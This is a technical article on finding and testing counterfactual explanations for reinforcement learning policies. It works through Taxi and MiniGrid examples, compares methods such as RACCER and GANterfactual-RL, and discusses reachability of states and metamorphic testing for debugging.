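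But finding the first flip depends largely on luck. A query reveals only the action, and the car waits in both of those candidates, so the search has no reason to prefer them to any others. Once it has a flip, it can improve on it. In Blanc and colleagues' worst case, where the nearest flip changes a combination of four out of 20 features, even 1,000 queries have at most about a 21% chance of finding it.

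Access to the policy's action scores greatly helps the search. If changing the light to green raises the score for "drive" but the car still waits, the search can keep the green light and try adding other changes.

Another option is to train a second agent to search for counterfactuals. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) does this for classifiers, with an agent that learns which feature to change at each step. Because the agent can take several steps, it can pass through states that don't flip the output. A trained search may save time if the developer has many decisions to explain, but it doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactuals.

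If any of these searches fails, the developer learns only that none of the states it tried produced a flip. If one succeeds, the distance to the flip it found is an upper bound on ρ*, and she can get a lower bound from a partial outward search. Suppose an evolutionary search finds a flip at distance 5 in the problem with 20 factors. If she then checks every state up to distance 3 and finds no flip, ρ* must be 4 or 5. She can report that range, or search the much larger layer at distance 4 to determine which value is correct.

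## Checking whether the counterfactual state can occur

A search can return a state in which the policy chooses a different action, but which never occurs when the agent runs. The agent had no experience of such a state in training and will never have to act in it, so the developer needs to know that the state doesn't occur before she draws conclusions from it.

### Four kinds of state

A changed state can fall into one of four groups:

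- Impossible states contradict themselves or the rules of the world. An example is a passenger who is both in the taxi and at Green.
- Unreachable states are consistent, but no episode from a permitted starting state ever arrives at them.
- Some states are reachable only in another episode. The agent cannot get to them from the seed state, but it may meet them on another day.
- The rest are reachable from the seed state by some sequence of actions.

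No combination of Taxi's four factors describes an impossible state, so its 500 states divide among the other three groups. For each of the 25 taxi squares and four destinations, the passenger can be in the taxi or at one of the three landmarks that are not the destination, which gives 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 states. An episode can start in the 300 states where the passenger is at a landmark, but not in the 100 where the passenger is in the taxi.

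In the remaining 100 states, the passenger is at the destination. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, this normally marks the end of an episode, so it can happen only at the moment of delivery, when the taxi is on the same square. There is one such state for each of the four destinations, which brings the total to 404. The policy never has to act in these states because the episode is over.

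Episodes never reach the other 96 states, but the environment can still run from them. The transition table in gmgn, a Rust library that reproduces Taxi-v3, has an entry for all 500 states. No episode starts with the passenger already at the destination. If a program placed the passenger at Yellow with Yellow as the destination, the taxi could drive there, pick the passenger up and drop them off on the same square for the usual twenty points.

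Under the default settings, the destination stays the same throughout an episode. The taxi can therefore reach only the 101 states with destination Yellow from the corner state s₀ = (0, 0, 0, 2), including s₀ and the delivery state. Another 303 states belong to episodes with other destinations.

The nine neighbours of s₀ differ greatly in how they could come about:

| Change to s₀ | Where it can occur | Fewest actions from s₀ |
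|---|---|---|
| Taxi one row down | Same episode | 1 |
| Taxi one column right | Same episode | 1 |
| Passenger in the taxi | Same episode | 1 |
| Passenger at Blue | Same episode | 16 |
| Passenger at Green | Same episode | 18 |
| Destination Green | Another episode | – |
| Destination Blue | Another episode | – |
| Destination Red | Only at the end of another episode | – |
| Passenger at Yellow | Never | – |

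An episode can start with the passenger at Green, but the taxi can also move the passenger there during an episode. It can pick the passenger up, drive eight squares to Green, drop them off and drive eight squares back. In gmgn's code, a taxi that drops its passenger at the wrong landmark loses only the usual one point, and the episode continues. (According to a comment in the file, any drop-off ends the episode, but the code ends it only after a correct one.)

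The fully trained policy changes its action in seven of these nine states, including all six in which the taxi or the passenger has moved. One of its minimal counterfactual states, the passenger at Yellow, therefore never arises. In the other state where its action changes, the destination is different. If the new destination is Red, the episode is already over, so the network was not trained to choose any particular action there.

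The groups depend on the environment's settings. With a fickle passenger, a taxi in s₀ could make the first pick-up and drive one square, and the destination might then change to Green. The taxi could drive back and drop the passenger at Red. The state with destination Green would then be four actions from the seed state instead of in another episode.

Whether a state can occur also depends on whether we consider all possible actions or only those the agent would choose. The trained taxi could leave its passenger at Green on the way to Yellow, but presumably never would. The untrained taxi in s₀ drives into the wall for the rest of the episode, so under its own policy it never reaches any other state. Here, "reachable from the seed state" means that some sequence of actions leads there, whether or not the agent would choose it.

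### A goal that stays in one corner

In MiniGrid, the doubtful factor is the position of the goal, which is almost certainly in the same corner in every episode. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* page mentions a random start only for the agent. rlevo-environments, another Rust library that reproduces the environment, puts a single goal at (size − 2, size − 2), which is (4, 4) in a 6×6 room. The goal is also there in Elashkin and Grumberg's examples.

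Most of the state space is unreachable because the goal stays in its corner. The room has 16 squares inside its walls. If the agent and the goal could each be on any of them, the factors would describe 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 states. With the goal in its corner, the agent only has to act in 15 × 4 = 60 of these.

The unreachable states are still worth keeping, though. An agent trained in this room can earn full reward by learning to go to the bottom-right corner, without responding to the green square. It would behave the same in all 60 reachable states as an agent that heads for the green square, but moving the square can distinguish the two.

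A single flip would still be weak evidence that the agent follows the goal, because a network may respond almost arbitrarily to an input unlike any in its training. The developer should move the goal to several squares and see whether the agent consistently turns towards it.

### Whether an explanation should include unreachable states

Elashkin and Grumberg include unreachable states on purpose, to probe the policy's logic in situations that ordinary episodes may never produce.

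In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) object to relying on similarity alone. A similar state may be many actions away or impossible to reach, and in an environment with random events it may have changed by the time someone gets there. They worry that users will follow an explanation as advice, spend time on it and not get the promised result. RACCER therefore looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose the desired action. Such a forward-looking explanation is sometimes called a prefactual. An example is "if you increase your income, you will be approved", as opposed to "had your income been higher, you would have been approved", which is about the past.

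As with fixed factors, much of the disagreement comes from different purposes. A user wants advice she can follow, while a developer wants to know which inputs matter. Requiring every counterfactual state to be reachable from the seed state would prevent the developer from testing some inputs. In Taxi, RACCER could never return a state with a different destination, so a developer could not use it to check whether the pick-up depends on the destination.

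### How RACCER searches

RACCER takes the current state x, a foil action a′, the policy M and a simulator. It scores each sequence of actions A by three quantities:

- Reachability: R(x, A) = the number of actions in A
- Fidelity: F(x, A) = 1 − the product of the probabilities of the actions in A
- Stochastic certainty: S(x, A, a′) = 1 − P[M(x′) = a′], where x′ is the state that follows A

Lower is better for all three, although the names "fidelity" and "stochastic certainty" suggest the opposite. Gajcin and Dusparic also call stochastic certainty "stochastic uncertainty", which fits better.

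Fidelity measures how likely the agent itself is to take the route to the counterfactual state. In one example, an agent needs a red or a blue key to open a door. The explanation that it would have gone to the door after collecting the red key might be true, but it gives a misleading picture of the agent's behaviour if the agent strongly prefers the blue key.

RACCER gets the probabilities by applying the softmax function to the Q-values at each step. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger probabilities. This requires access to the Q-values as well as the chosen action, which is more than black-box access as defined here, although Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as model-agnostic.

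The probabilities are also somewhat artificial for a deterministic policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Two actions with Q-values of 5 and 4 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the Q-values would be 50 and 40, and the second action's probability would fall to about 0.005%. The fidelity scores would then be very different, even though the optimal policy would be the same.

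RACCER estimates stochastic certainty by running the sequence N times in the simulator and subtracting from 1 the share of runs that end with the agent choosing a′. The formula in the 2023 preprint of *RACCER* omits the subtraction, which reverses its meaning. The experiments used ten runs, which gives a standard error of more than nine percentage points for a sequence that works 90% of the time.

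The three scores add up to a loss, with weights α, β and γ:

L(x, A, a′) = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a′)

RACCER first scales R to between 0 and 1. For example, a user might ask what would make the trained taxi in s₀ drive south. It would probably do so with the passenger aboard, since Yellow is straight down, and perhaps also with the passenger waiting at Green. Both states are at hybrid distance 1. This example assumes that softmax gives 90% to the taxi's preferred action and 2% to each of the others, that all three weights are 1, and that R is the number of actions divided by 20, the maximum in the experiments.

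| | Passenger aboard | Passenger at Green |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needed | 1 | 18 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.10 | at least 0.98 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.15 | at least 1.88 |

F is at least 0.98 for the second state because the route includes dropping the passenger at the wrong landmark, which has a probability of 2%. S is 0 in both cases because the taxi always moves as directed.

RACCER cannot try every sequence, so it builds a tree of promising ones. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action. In each round, the search does the following:

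1. It walks from the root to the edge of the tree, choosing an action at each state on the way.
2. It tries every action from the state it arrives at and adds the resulting states to the tree. If an action has random results, it samples from them.
3. It scores the new states and updates the average scores along the path back to the root.

On the walk, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

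Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Here Q(n, a) is the average score of the states that follow action a from state n, not the agent's Q-value. N(n) counts visits to n, and N(n, a) counts how often the search has tried a there. The second term gives a bonus to actions the search has rarely tried. With C = 1 and 100 visits to n, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30 and one tried twice gets 1.52. A larger C makes the search explore more widely.

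After a fixed number of rounds, 300 in the experiments, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose a′ and returns the best one left. With six actions and no randomness, 259 rounds would be enough to try every sequence of up to four actions. RACCER finds states further away only if the search picks the right branches, so it isn't guaranteed to find the state with the lowest loss, and it can miss a counterfactual state altogether.

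Anyone reimplementing the method should check the signs. Gajcin and Dusparic write that the search minimises L, but they list all three weights as −1, which would reward long and unreliable sequences. The formula for the walk favours high values, so the program presumably maximises the negative of the sum.

### RACCER against a generative network

Gajcin and Dusparic used two environments to compare RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a generative network that turns a state into one where the agent should choose the requested action. In Stochastic GridWorld, a 5×5 grid, the agent needs a clear line along a row or column to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot, and they can reappear after the agent chops them down. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with icy squares on which a move may fail.

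The tests used a fully trained agent and one with a tenth of the training. GANterfactual-RL returned a state every time, but many of its states were unrealistic or invalid (an invalid state is one in which the agent does not choose the requested action). RACCER often returned no state, but those it did return were always realistic and valid.

| Task and agent | GANterfactual-RL: realistic | GANterfactual-RL: valid | RACCER: returned a state |
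|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic GridWorld, full training | 76% | 58% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic GridWorld, a tenth of the training | 47% | 55% | 77.6% |
| Frozen Lake, full training | 100% | 46% | 80.75% |
| Frozen Lake, a tenth of the training | 100% | 20% | 43.5% |

Gajcin and Dusparic describe coverage as RACCER's one weakness. Coverage is the share of questions for which a method returns any state, including states in which the agent doesn't choose the requested action, which aren't valid answers. RACCER gave valid answers to 75.4% of the questions about the fully trained GridWorld agent, compared with 58% for GANterfactual-RL, and it is also ahead in the other three rows of the table.

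Many of RACCER's failures were also unavoidable. It returned nothing for 123 of the 500 GridWorld questions, and in 80 of those a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. For example, it never needs to move left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. That leaves 43 real misses, or 8.6%. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 failures were of this kind, which leaves five misses in 400 questions. (That is 1.25%, although the paper prints 0.0125%.)

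The results for the partly trained agents matter more for debugging, and RACCER's are mixed. Gajcin and Dusparic describe its performance as comparable at both levels of training, but its coverage in Frozen Lake fell by almost half.

The test for whether a state was "realistic" was also easy to pass. A GridWorld state passed if it had an agent and a dragon, and trees and walls only in the middle column. A Frozen Lake state needed only an agent and a goal, which is why both methods scored 100% there. Neither test required the state to be reachable from the one under study.

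The comparison on RACCER's own three measures is less informative than it looks. In GridWorld, RACCER's average reachability score was 0.13, which would be two or three actions if the scale is a fraction of 20, and GANterfactual-RL's was 0.98. Gajcin and Dusparic scored each generated state by looking for it in a tree of the agent's possible futures, and gave it the worst score, 1, if it wasn't there. The 0.98 therefore means that they found very few of GANterfactual-RL's states, not that the states were about 20 actions away. RACCER also had an advantage because it searches for states that score low on these measures.

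### Thirty-eight features and five bike stations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* tests the same approaches on a larger problem. It presents EARL, a Python library with GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER and two variants that replace the tree with an evolutionary search. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for different actions from there. Going back is useful when an action cannot be undone. For example, a robot without a charger cannot regain battery power, but it could have arrived with more by taking a shorter route.

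The test simulates five bike-sharing stations. A state has 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. The agent chooses which station to take bikes from, which to send them to, and how many to move. The experiment covered 100 states in which the choice of action made a large difference.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
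|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.00073 | 191.2 | 34.8 | 70.7 |
| Training beforehand | about 14 hours | none | none | none |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

(The 14 hours come from the paper's results table. Its text says about 16.)

For explaining a single decision, even the slowest search is far quicker than training a generative network. Including training, the network takes less total time than RACCER after about 260 explanations, and less than RACCER-Advance after about 1,440. A new policy would probably need a new network, because the training examples are sorted by the action the old policy chose.

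A state counted as plausible if it obeyed three rules about station capacity, such as not storing more bikes than a station can hold. The RACCER methods get their states by running the simulator, so one would expect 100% of them to be plausible. GANterfactual-RL's 82% is an upper limit on the share of its states that could occur, since a state can respect every station's capacity and still combine features that never occur together.

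All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the task made this easy. Any change of action counted as a flip, even sending six bikes instead of five, and the agent has about 250 combinations of stations and bike numbers to choose from.

When the counterfactual state must be reachable, it can differ from the original in many features, as the last row of the table shows. RACCER's states differed in about 12 of the 38 features, and RACCER-Advance's in about 22, because each action moves bikes while customers come and go and the weather may change. The developer learns that the agent would act differently in a situation that can really arise, but not which of the 12 differences was responsible. To find out, she has to restore features one at a time, which will often produce states that cannot occur.

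### Which states to keep

The developer should choose the states to keep according to her question:

| Question | States to keep |
|---|---|
| Does the action depend on this factor? | Every state the policy accepts |
| Will the policy make a mistake in use? | States reachable in any episode, except those where the episode is over |
| What could lead to a different action from here? | States reachable from the seed state |
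| What would the agent do with a faulty sensor reading? | Any reading the fault could produce, even an impossible one |

I think the second row is the right default for most debugging, but neither method applies it. Elashkin and Grumberg's search can return a strange action in a state that will never occur. RACCER leaves out every state that belongs to another episode, although a wrong action there will do just as much harm when that episode occurs.

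Considering only reachable states can increase the flip distance, as fixing a factor can. Suppose moving MiniGrid's goal by one square flips the action but produces an unreachable state, and the nearest flip with the goal in its usual corner requires two changes. The flip distance is then 1, and the distance to the nearest reachable flip is 2. The developer should report both. She should also check which states are reachable in each layer as she searches, because deleting unreachable states from the network of neighbours can block paths to reachable ones.

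How she checks a state depends on the size of the environment. In Taxi, she only needs to check that the passenger is not at the destination without the taxi. In other small environments, she can run a breadth-first search over the simulator's states, with actions as links. A search from every permitted starting state finds all the reachable states, and a search from the seed state finds the fewest actions needed to reach each state in the same episode. The second search requires a simulator that she can set to a chosen state. EARL's programmers had to add this function to the bike simulation.

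In a large environment, she can often confirm that a state is reachable, for example by finding it in a log, but an incomplete search that fails to find a state doesn't prove it unreachable. A state that RACCER misses in 300 rounds may still be five actions away. She should label such a state "not found", report how far the search went, and reserve "unreachable" for states that a rule or a complete search excludes. She would label the state with the passenger at Yellow "never arises" and the one with the passenger at Green "reachable in 18 actions, or at the start of another episode".

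## Reading the result and testing for a fault

A minimal counterfactual state shows where a policy changes its action, but not whether either action is wrong. A taxi may be right to pick up its passenger on one square and drive north from the next, and driving north from both may be a fault. To find a fault, the developer also needs to know what the agent should have done. Taxi and MiniGrid are small enough for her to work this out from the map, so a reader can check how Elashkin and Grumberg interpret their results.

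### What the experiments found

In Taxi, Elashkin and Grumberg studied a deep Q-network when it was untrained, halfway through training, and near-optimal at the end. They explained its action in two states. In the pick-up state, (0, 0, 0, 2), the taxi and the passenger are both at Red. In the navigation state, (0, 1, 2, 1), the taxi is in the top row and second column, the passenger is waiting at Yellow in the bottom-left corner, and the destination is Green.

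The MiniGrid experiment used one agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns a probability for each action. The goal was at (4, 4) in both states.

| State | Policy | Action | States in the region | Neighbours that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, pick-up | Untrained | north | 9 | 1 to 8 of 9 |
| Taxi, pick-up | Half-trained | pick up | 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Taxi, pick-up | Fully trained | pick up | 3 | 7 of 9 |
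| Taxi, navigation | Half-trained | north | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Taxi, navigation | Fully trained | south | 125 | at least 1 of 10 |
| MiniGrid, agent at (1, 2) | PPO | forward | 16 | at least 1 |
| MiniGrid, agent at (2, 1) | PPO | forward | 2 | all but 1 |

The last column follows from the others. For example, a region of two states contains the seed state and one neighbour, so all the other neighbours must flip.

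Elashkin and Grumberg's main finding is that training shrinks the regions of actions that need precision, such as picking up and dropping off, and enlarges the regions of navigation actions. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pick-up state and one navigation state in a single network. They report no drop-off state and no repeated training runs.

### Region size is not a score

A large region does not show that a policy is good. A taxi that drives north in all 500 states has the largest possible region and no counterfactual states, but it never delivers a passenger. In the pick-up state, the untrained network's region contains nine states, compared with three for the trained network.

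A correct pick-up should have a small region, because the taxi may pick up only on the passenger's square. When both are at Red, the agent has to act if the destination is Yellow, Green or Blue. The trained region matches this count, with three states that differ only in destination, but the developer has to check which destinations they are. The policy is right if the missing destination is Red. If it is Blue, the region still has three states, but the taxi fails to pick up passengers at Red who are going to Blue.

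For navigation, size is an even less reliable guide. A count of squares on the Taxi map shows that south begins a shortest route in 180 of the 500 states. This count treats a passenger who is already at the destination as still waiting for the taxi. South is the only best move in 80 of those states, and another direction is equally good in the other 100. Two perfect policies can break those ties differently and so have regions of very different sizes. The trained policy's 125 states are therefore consistent with perfect driving but don't prove it.

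A tie probably also explains one of the flips. In the navigation state, one of the trained policy's minimal counterfactual states changes only the taxi's position, and the taxi drives west instead of south. The new position could be one column left, one column right or one row down. In the first two positions, driving west would run into a wall, so if the policy is near-optimal, the taxi must be one row down. From there, south and west both begin a four-move route to the passenger. The taxi has probably only switched between two equally good routes, although Elashkin and Grumberg present this as a sensitive decision boundary.

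### One wrong action and ten flips

The half-trained taxi chooses north in the navigation state. Elashkin and Grumberg describe this as moving away from the target, but the taxi is already in the top row, so it keeps hitting the wall and ends with −200, like the untrained taxi at Red. The best possible score from this state is 6, because the taxi needs 14 actions at −1 each before the delivery, which earns 20.

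An average score could easily hide this. If all 300 starting states are equally likely, the bad one lowers the average by only about 0.7 points, and a 100-episode evaluation has a 72% chance of never starting there.

All ten neighbours flip: the three with the taxi one step away, the four with the passenger elsewhere and the three with a different destination. The minimal counterfactual set therefore does not single out any factor as the cause. Two of the ten can never arise, because the passenger is already at the destination without the taxi, but the other eight can.

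Elashkin and Grumberg call this a "confused" part of the policy, but it can be read more favourably. North is also wrong in all ten neighbouring states, so a perfect policy would choose something else there too. When the seed action is wrong, a small region is better than a large one because the policy doesn't repeat the mistake in neighbouring states. The taxi may drive correctly in all ten neighbours, or it may choose some other wrong action in each. The size of the region is 1 in both cases, and the developer can distinguish them only by comparing each new action with the best one for that state.

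### Two states in an empty room

The MiniGrid agent moves forward in both states. Elashkin and Grumberg describe the region of 16 as a "corridor" of stability and the region of two as brittle, with the agent on a "razor's edge".

Forward is the correct action in both states Elashkin and Grumberg examined. Suppose the goal is *a* squares ahead and *b* squares to one side. Going forward first takes *a* + *b* moves and one turn, while turning first takes the same number of moves and two turns. So an agent facing right or down should move forward as long as the goal is somewhere ahead. With the goal in its usual corner, that covers 12 states facing down and 12 facing right. Steps between neighbouring states connect all 24, so in a perfect policy they belong to the same region, which includes both of the examined states.

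This makes the region of two states more informative than its size alone. With the goal in place, the state with the agent at (2, 1) has four neighbours in which forward is still the only best action. In three of them the agent is one square away, and in the fourth its heading is switched between right and down. A region of two states can include at most one of these neighbours, so in at least three of them the agent does something worse than moving forward.

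The larger region doesn't show that the policy is free of faults either. At its edge, a sideways step of one square makes the agent turn. Turning immediately wastes an action because the goal is still both ahead and to the side after that step, so both states have faulty neighbours. Elashkin and Grumberg, however, consider the turn logical because the agent has to realign with the goal. A wasted turn is a minor fault if the agent then carries on, but a serious one if it turns right in one state and left in the next, because it will never reach the goal.

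### Words that need a test

"Confused", "brittle" and "lack of confidence" are interpretations that don't follow from a list of actions. The agent always goes forward at (2, 1). The actions it takes in neighbouring states don't show how strongly it prefers forward there, because a policy can assign an action 99% probability in one state and 1% in the next. The developer can read PPO's action probabilities directly if they are available. The "minor environmental noise" that Elashkin and Grumberg suggest would make the agent switch actions could do so only if it moved the agent or changed its observation by a full square.

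Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found the same habit in work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a game screen that most affect an agent's output. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, and only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and they could not think of an experiment that would prove it false.

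Their remedy is to state what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow, then change the game and check whether it does. A popular claim is that agents playing Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim through a tunnel in the bricks. If that explained why the map highlighted the tunnel, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways, but it didn't. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score in four ways reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts but barely changed the highlighting.

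A counterfactual search changes the state directly, so it avoids the weakest step in those papers. The words used to describe its result still need to be replaced with claims that the developer can test and could find false. For example, "confused" could become "the policy chooses a worse action than necessary in most reachable states within distance 2", and "lacks confidence" could become "the policy gives the forward action a probability below 60%".

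She must also watch for what Atrey and colleagues call fat-hand interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. Moving the taxi off the pick-up square changes both its row and whether it is with the passenger. If the action flips, the network may have learned to pick up beside a passenger, or only to pick up in the top-left corner. Moving both the taxi and the passenger to Green distinguishes these possibilities. That state is at distance 5, well outside the region around Red, so the search for the nearest flip would never test it. A policy that has fully learned when to pick up will choose "pick up" in exactly 12 of the 400 states where it has to act, three for each landmark. Checking this takes 400 queries.

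### Patterns and what to try next

The pattern of flips suggests where to look, although each pattern has an innocent explanation as well.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The action flips when a relevant factor changes | The policy responds to something the task depends on | Check that the new action is right in the changed state |
| It flips when an irrelevant factor changes | A harmless tie, or a dependence the policy should not have | Compare the action scores, then the best actions |
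| It does not flip where the task requires it | The policy ignores that factor, at least here | Vary the factor alone in several other states |
| Every neighbour flips | An isolated error, a rightly narrow action, or erratic behaviour | Compare the seed state and each neighbour with the best actions |
| The top two actions nearly tie | Small errors in the estimates decide the action | Run both actions forward |
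| It flips only in states that cannot occur | The policy depends on that factor, but not in use | Continue to the nearest reachable flip |

The third row is easy to overlook because a search for flips doesn't list the states where the action stayed the same. Suppose a taxi picks up its passenger at Red and then chooses "pick up" again. The action should have flipped once the passenger was aboard, and the taxi loses ten points on every step that it repeats "pick up". To catch this, the developer has to write down, before she looks at the results, which changes should alter the action.

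Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on the state. The destination should not affect where the taxi drives while the passenger is waiting, except to break a tie, but it should determine the whole route once the passenger is aboard.

### Checking the state, the scores and the best action

It makes sense to start with the quickest test, which is to reproduce the action. The developer resubmits the seed state, decodes the input the network receives, and checks that it describes the situation she intended. The navigation state corresponds to the integer 29. If a program swaps row and column, it submits 109 instead, which places the taxi one row down in the leftmost column. Moving north from there really would take it away from Yellow. Coordinate order also matters in MiniGrid. One of the counterfactual states for the agent at (2, 1) moves it up one cell, to an ordinary square if the row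 comes first but into the wall if the column does.

Next, she compares the action scores, if she has access to them. Taxi's rewards give her a scale for judging the gap between them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best achievable value from the navigation state is about 4.25. Driving into the wall once and then behaving perfectly is worth −1 + 0.99 × 4.25, or about 3.21. The true gap is only 1.04 points, so the network can choose the wall if its errors on the two actions add up to slightly more than a point. For an illegal pick-up, the gap would be about ten points, so choosing it would suggest a much worse problem than imprecise estimates.

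She can then compare the policy with an optimal one. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a standard planning algorithm can calculate the true value of all 3,000 state-action pairs almost immediately. For each state, she should list every action that ties for best and count the policy as wrong only if it chooses an action not on the list. In the pick-up state the list is just "pick up", and in the navigation state it is "south" and "west".

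Each flip then falls into one of four groups. A change from one right action to another needs no repair. A change from a wrong action to a right one marks the edge of the fault. A change from right to wrong shows a fault in the neighbour rather than in the seed state, as in MiniGrid. A change from one wrong action to another shows little except that the policy is bad in both states, as when the untrained taxi at Red drives east or west instead of north with the passenger still beside it.

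### When nobody can compute the best action

In a large environment, calculating the best action may be impossible. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) defines a bug as a state in which the policy is worse than optimal for some testing objective, and points out that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where they can run a program but have nothing to check its output against.

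Metamorphic testing checks how two outputs relate, so the tester does not need to know the correct value of either. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. A tester may not know 20! or 21!, but the second should be 21 times the first. The paper applies such relations to an agent's states and actions, without assuming that any particular action is correct.

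For Taxi, one relation might be that changing the destination doesn't change the action while the passenger is waiting. This turns the second row of the table into an automatic test, with three follow-up states for every seed state. The test needs an exception for ties, or it will report a fault whenever a taxi switches between equally short routes. It also misses many faults, since even the taxi that always drives north satisfies the relation. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) stress in *Gimitest* that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

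A stronger relation compares how well the policy does from two states. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, look for pairs in which state t is easier than state s but the policy does worse from t. If V\* is the best possible score and Vπ is the policy's own, then

V\*(t) ≥ V\*(s) ≥ Vπ(s) > Vπ(t)

so the policy must be doing worse than it could from t. Nobody has to calculate V\*, only to know that t is easier. Eniser and colleagues wrote such relations by hand for three games, by making obstacles easier to avoid, and used them to find failures that the agent could have avoided. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives them automatically for classical planning problems.

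Neighbouring states are a natural source of pairs. In the navigation state, the half-trained taxi is five moves from the passenger. One column to the right, on the other side of the wall, it would be six moves away with everything else the same. If the policy delivers the passenger from the harder state but gets stuck in the easier one, we can tell that the navigation state is a bug without knowing the right action. In general, the inequality shows only that the policy takes a bad action somewhere on the way from t, which may be after the first step.

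Such a test has to start an episode in a chosen state, which many environments don't support. Gimitest wraps the environment's reset and step functions so the developer can set the starting conditions and log what happens.

### Running the alternatives forward

The next test, like COViz, lets the policy continue after the original action and after a forced alternative, then compares the outcomes. If the half-trained taxi delivers the passenger after a forced move south, the original action was the only fault. The taxi won't drive straight back north after that move, because the square below is one of the ten flips, the neighbours where it chooses a different action. If the environment has random events, such as Taxi's rain, she has to repeat both runs many times and compare the averages.

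She can also change what the search looks for, since a badly trained agent's nearest different action is often another mistake. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool for debugging simulated car systems. In DeCaF, a changed input counts as a counterfactual only if it turns a failed test into a passed one. In one example, the engine exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute, and DeCaF keeps it under the limit by changing the throttle at two moments and the brake at one.

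DeCaF proposes changes using a learned approximation of the system, then replays each proposal in the simulator. The replay was essential because many proposed fixes failed in simulation. One version, which combined a genetic algorithm with a random forest, proposed a fix for all 402 failing tests, but on average only 70% worked when simulated. Random search with the same kind of model achieved 46%, and the best version fixed 82%.

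Ghazal and colleagues also test whether each change was necessary by undoing the changes to one input at a time and simulating again. They test whether the changes are sufficient by keeping them and randomising everything else 50 times. The version that fixed the most tests scored 0.88 for sufficiency but only 0.55 for necessity, so many of its fixes included unnecessary changes.

For a taxi, the equivalent is the nearest state from which the policy completes the delivery. The developer searches outward as before, but runs a whole episode from each state instead of querying the policy for one action. This takes up to 200 queries per state. Like the nearest flip, the nearest successful state never includes an unnecessary change. If no such state exists, as may well be true of the untrained network, the single-step anomaly is only one sign of a policy that can't complete deliveries at all.

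In DeCaF, changing the throttle is a possible remedy because a driver can use it differently, but moving the passenger does not fix a taxi policy that fails to respond to them. Finding a nearby state where the policy succeeds helps to locate the fault, but the policy still needs repair.

### Finding out where the fault came from

Once the developer is sure the action is wrong, she can check how often training visited the state. This count is particularly informative when the action drives into a wall. A deep Q-network learns from a step by moving its estimate for the action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Driving into a wall leads back to the same state. If north leads into the wall and has the highest estimate, say 5, its target is −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95, so each update from that step lowers the estimate until another action has a higher one.

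An error like this should therefore disappear if the taxi visits the state often enough during training, and the taxi did choose south by the end. If the log records only a handful of visits before the halfway point, the likely cause is too little experience. If it records thousands and the error persists, she should suspect the input, the network or the training code. She should count the episodes that include the state rather than the steps spent in it, because a stuck taxi can visit the same state 200 times in one episode.

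The developer needs only one network to check whether this policy is faulty, because it will make the same mistake every time. She needs to train several networks from scratch if she wants to attribute the fault to the training method or claim that regions grow and shrink in a certain way.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot with identical settings and different random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test indicated they came from different methods. According to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still often overlook such variation.

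In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery and colleagues (2022) trained 11 agents with each of eight algorithms on three Atari games, altered the game states, and measured how much agents trained with the same algorithm agreed on what to do. High scores did not guarantee agreement. Two equally good taxi networks might therefore have quite different minimal counterfactual states, particularly in situations that training rarely or never produced.

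A precise result from one training run can give the wrong direction for an effect. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can decline to act, measured a behavioural dependence in three training runs with the same reward and got +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its run, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

The number of runs limits what the developer can conclude. If the anomaly appears in nine networks out of ten, the cause probably lies in something they share, such as the reward or the encoding. If it appears in none of ten new networks, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

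### Repairing the policy and searching again

The strongest test of a diagnosis is to repair the suspected fault. If the developer thinks the half-trained taxi lacked experience, she can start more training episodes in and around the navigation state. If she thinks the program swapped row and column, she can correct only the encoding. Either diagnosis gains support if its specific repair works and an equal amount of ordinary training doesn't.

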